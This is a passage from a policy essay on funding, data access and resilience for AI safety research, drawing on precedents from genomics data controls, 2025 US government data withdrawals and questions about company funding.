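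The mission could also draw money and attention away from safety research. Bruch reports that the new NAIRR operations centre is "specifically aligned" with it. According to the policy news service AIP, Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman who supports the mission, complained that the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants and proposed a 7% cut to the department's science office. Zhang notes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. None of this shows that safety researchers have lost money. Reserving 1% of the $5 billion for them would provide $50 million, more than the Alignment Project's total funding.

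### Published sequences and rebuilt viruses

Genomics has the longest record of worry about the misuse of public data. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook University made infectious poliovirus without a sample of the virus, using its published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA bought by mail order. In 2005 American government scientists and their partners reported that they had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Other researchers had worked out its genes from victims' preserved tissue and published them.

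Both projects had defenders. Wimmer's project showed that a virus can return even after it is eradicated, which matters for deciding when to stop vaccinating. The 1918 work helped explain why that virus was so deadly, and an American advisory board on biosecurity supported publication. Open sequences also save lives. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. No publicly known attack has used a virus rebuilt from a published sequence.

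However, a publication can become more dangerous after its release. The poliovirus work took about three years, but in 2003 another team assembled a smaller virus, which infects only bacteria, in two weeks. Nobody can withdraw a sequence once it has spread, so the main safeguards now apply to physical materials. Many companies that make DNA screen their orders, and American law restricts who may hold the 1918 virus.

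AI safety data can become more dangerous as AI improves. The Center for AI Safety's computing cluster supported work on a large collection of flawed source code, meant to help programs detect security flaws. In 2023 an attacker would have needed some skill to use such a collection, but by 2026 an AI agent could do much of that work. Funders should therefore judge a dataset by what people may be able to do with it in a few years.

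### Controlled access to genetic data

Genetic data about patients has tighter controls than viral sequences, mainly to protect privacy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps much of it in an archive called dbGaP. Getting access involves several steps:

1. A researcher describes the project, and an official at the researcher's institution signs the request.
2. A committee checks that the project fits what the patients agreed to.
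3. The researcher promises to keep the data secure and not to identify anyone.
4. The NIH grants access for a year, after which the researcher must report and renew.

NIH staff reported in 2014 that 2,221 researchers had used the archive and produced 924 papers. Access controls did not prevent useful research, though nobody knows how many papers an open archive would have produced.

The NIH has both tightened and loosened its controls on genetic data. It used to publish group averages, such as how common each genetic variant was among patients with diabetes. In 2008 a study showed that someone who already had a person's DNA data could use these averages to tell whether that person was in the group. Each variant alone reveals almost nothing, but small resemblances across many thousands of variants add up. The NIH quickly restricted access to the averages, and in 2018 it made most of them public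 again after judging that the benefits outweighed the risk.

The same problem could affect AI agents' activity logs. Removing a customer's name may not hide their identity if the log still contains a job title, a town and a list of appointments.

### Which safety datasets need limits?

Most safety data could be open, at least after a delay. The table matches some common kinds to their main danger.

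| Dataset | Main danger | Reasonable access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests that a model should refuse | Contamination | Open, with some questions held back |
| Near-miss reports | Identifying people or companies | Open summaries |
| Full logs from AI agents | Exposing personal data | Secure facility for approved researchers |
| Working methods for defeating safeguards | Use by criminals | Developers first, everyone after a fix |
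| Detailed tests of weapons knowledge | Teaching the knowledge | Approved testers only, with published scores |

Restricting access to a test set makes its errors harder to find. Suppose each team that uses the test set has a 5% chance of noticing a particular wrong answer. The chance that at least one team notices it is 99% if 100 teams use an open version, but 40% if only ten teams have access. A restricted test set therefore needs paid checkers to find errors that volunteers would otherwise find for free.

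Controls also exclude people for reasons unrelated to danger. An independent researcher may have no institution to sign a request. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled data, even for harmless projects. A similar rule for AI safety would shut out researchers in China, where companies make the best open-weight models. Regional committees with common standards could reduce these exclusions, and a deadline for decisions would help small teams that cannot wait six months.

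Alignment methods would still pose a danger if data were restricted. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a model that reliably does what its user wants can also serve a malicious user. Ouyang and colleagues saw a mild form of this when InstructGPT, told to be as biased as possible, produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The 2025 paper recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of possible misuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also raises concerns about misuse but opposes halting alignment research, because badly aligned models already harm people and more autonomous ones could cause worse harm.

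Public collections can also attract people who tamper with shared training data, so curators need to check contributions and record where they came from.

### When a government withdraws its data

Researchers who use public data depend on the government to keep supplying it. In early 2025 American agencies took down thousands of web pages and datasets, including a long-running survey of teenagers' health, many to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity. In February a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore much of the material. By then Harvard's law library had copied more than 300,000 datasets from the government's main data site.

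Changing a public dataset without notice may be worse than removing it. Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim examined 232 federal health datasets for *The Lancet* and found that agencies had substantially altered 114 of them in early 2025. Most of the changes replaced the word "gender" with "sex", and agencies acknowledged a change in only 15 of the altered datasets. People who were asked their gender did not necessarily report their sex, so the new label could mislead researchers who had no older copy.

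The U.S. government also cut back on weather data in 2025. The National Weather Service lost more than 500 employees in the first half of the year and reduced or stopped balloon launches at about a dozen stations. In May its parent agency, NOAA, stopped updating a database of disasters that cost at least $1 billion. In June the Defense Department announced that it would stop sharing satellite data that hurricane forecasters use, but it reversed the decision a month later.

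By early 2026 other institutions had repaired some of the damage. The nonprofit Climate Central had hired the scientist who ran the disaster database and had resumed publishing it, counting 23 such disasters in 2025. The weather service had permission to hire 450 people. In January Congress rejected a proposal to cut NOAA's budget by about a quarter and kept funding roughly level.

Balloon readings not taken in 2025 are lost for good, and experienced forecasters who left may not return. Defenders of the cuts are partly right that elected governments may change their priorities and that courts and legislators corrected the excesses. AI safety programmes have less protection than weather forecasts because far fewer people would notice their absence. The charity Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to support testing of frontier models, partly because it fears that the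 institutions that use the results "can be dismantled".

### Does company money change the research?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the Alignment Project's money, enough to pay for 12 of the 60 grants at the average award. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. All four sell AI systems or the computing that runs them. This conflict of interest is a reason to check whether they have influenced the project, but it does not prove that they have.

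There is good evidence that funders influence research in medicine. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. In AI, Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had asked its researchers in at least three cases not to present its technology negatively. But an employer has more power over a paper than a donor does. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with a team that had criticised Google, one of its major donors, but denied that Google had asked it to.

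No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has influenced the Alignment Project's choices or results. The UK AI Security Institute used expert reviewers and a moderation board to choose projects, and OpenAI was not yet a partner when the project launched in July 2025. Anthropic and Amazon were already partners, so applicants could have avoided topics that might offend them. Evaluators could look for this by comparing how often funded and rejected teams later publish findings that embarrass a donor.

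In NAIRR, companies openly influence the choice of topics, as Anthropic did with its offer to climate researchers. The NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* state that each resource has its own eligibility rules. No donor is known to have used its seat on the matching committee to block a project that might embarrass it.

For *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts on public computing. They warn that vouchers for commercial cloud services may subsidise the companies that already dominate. For example, a voucher spent at Google would help a safety team but also bring money to a developer of frontier models. They also advise governments to protect their computing strategies from industry lobbying.

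Refusing company money would avoid the conflict of interest but reduce the amount of research. The AI Safety Fund, for instance, raised over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities. A better safeguard is to let donors pay into a common pool without choosing projects or seeing results before publication. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses external reviewers when its own advisers apply for grants, and a fund could do the same when a project concerns a donor's products.

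### Copies, several funders and endowments

Copying is the cheapest way to protect data. Partners in the United States, Europe and Japan jointly maintain the Protein Data Bank, so its structures would survive the loss of any one partner. Archivists can also detect unannounced changes by regularly comparing digital fingerprints of the files in separate copies. Each extra copy of controlled data could leak, so two or three secure sites may be enough. Copying preserves only existing data, so somebody still has to collect new incident reports and write new test questions, and it cannot protect against the loss of a supercomputer.

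Having several funders can protect that continuing work. If a programme's only funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, the programme has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. With five equal and independent funders, each with the same 10% risk, the chance of losing more than half the money is below 1%, although the chance of losing at least one funder rises to 41%. Real funders are not fully independent, since a recession can make several governments cut spending at once. Funders from different countries and sectors share fewer of these risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* combines a charity, a company and a British government agency.

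A fund also depends on its manager. The AI Safety Fund had many donors but one manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund survived and made new grants. Having a single funder as well is much worse, as the CVE list showed when it nearly lost its only contract in spring 2025.

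An endowment offers the most independence because investment income funds the programme, as at the Wellcome Trust. But an endowment that spends 4% a year needs £25 for every £1 of annual spending, so the Alignment Project's £27 million would have supported only two or three average grants a year instead of 60 at once. That is poor value if alignment research is urgent. An endowment makes more sense for small, permanent tasks. For example, £25 million could provide £1 million a year to maintain an incident archive and its copies, regardless of the next government's views.
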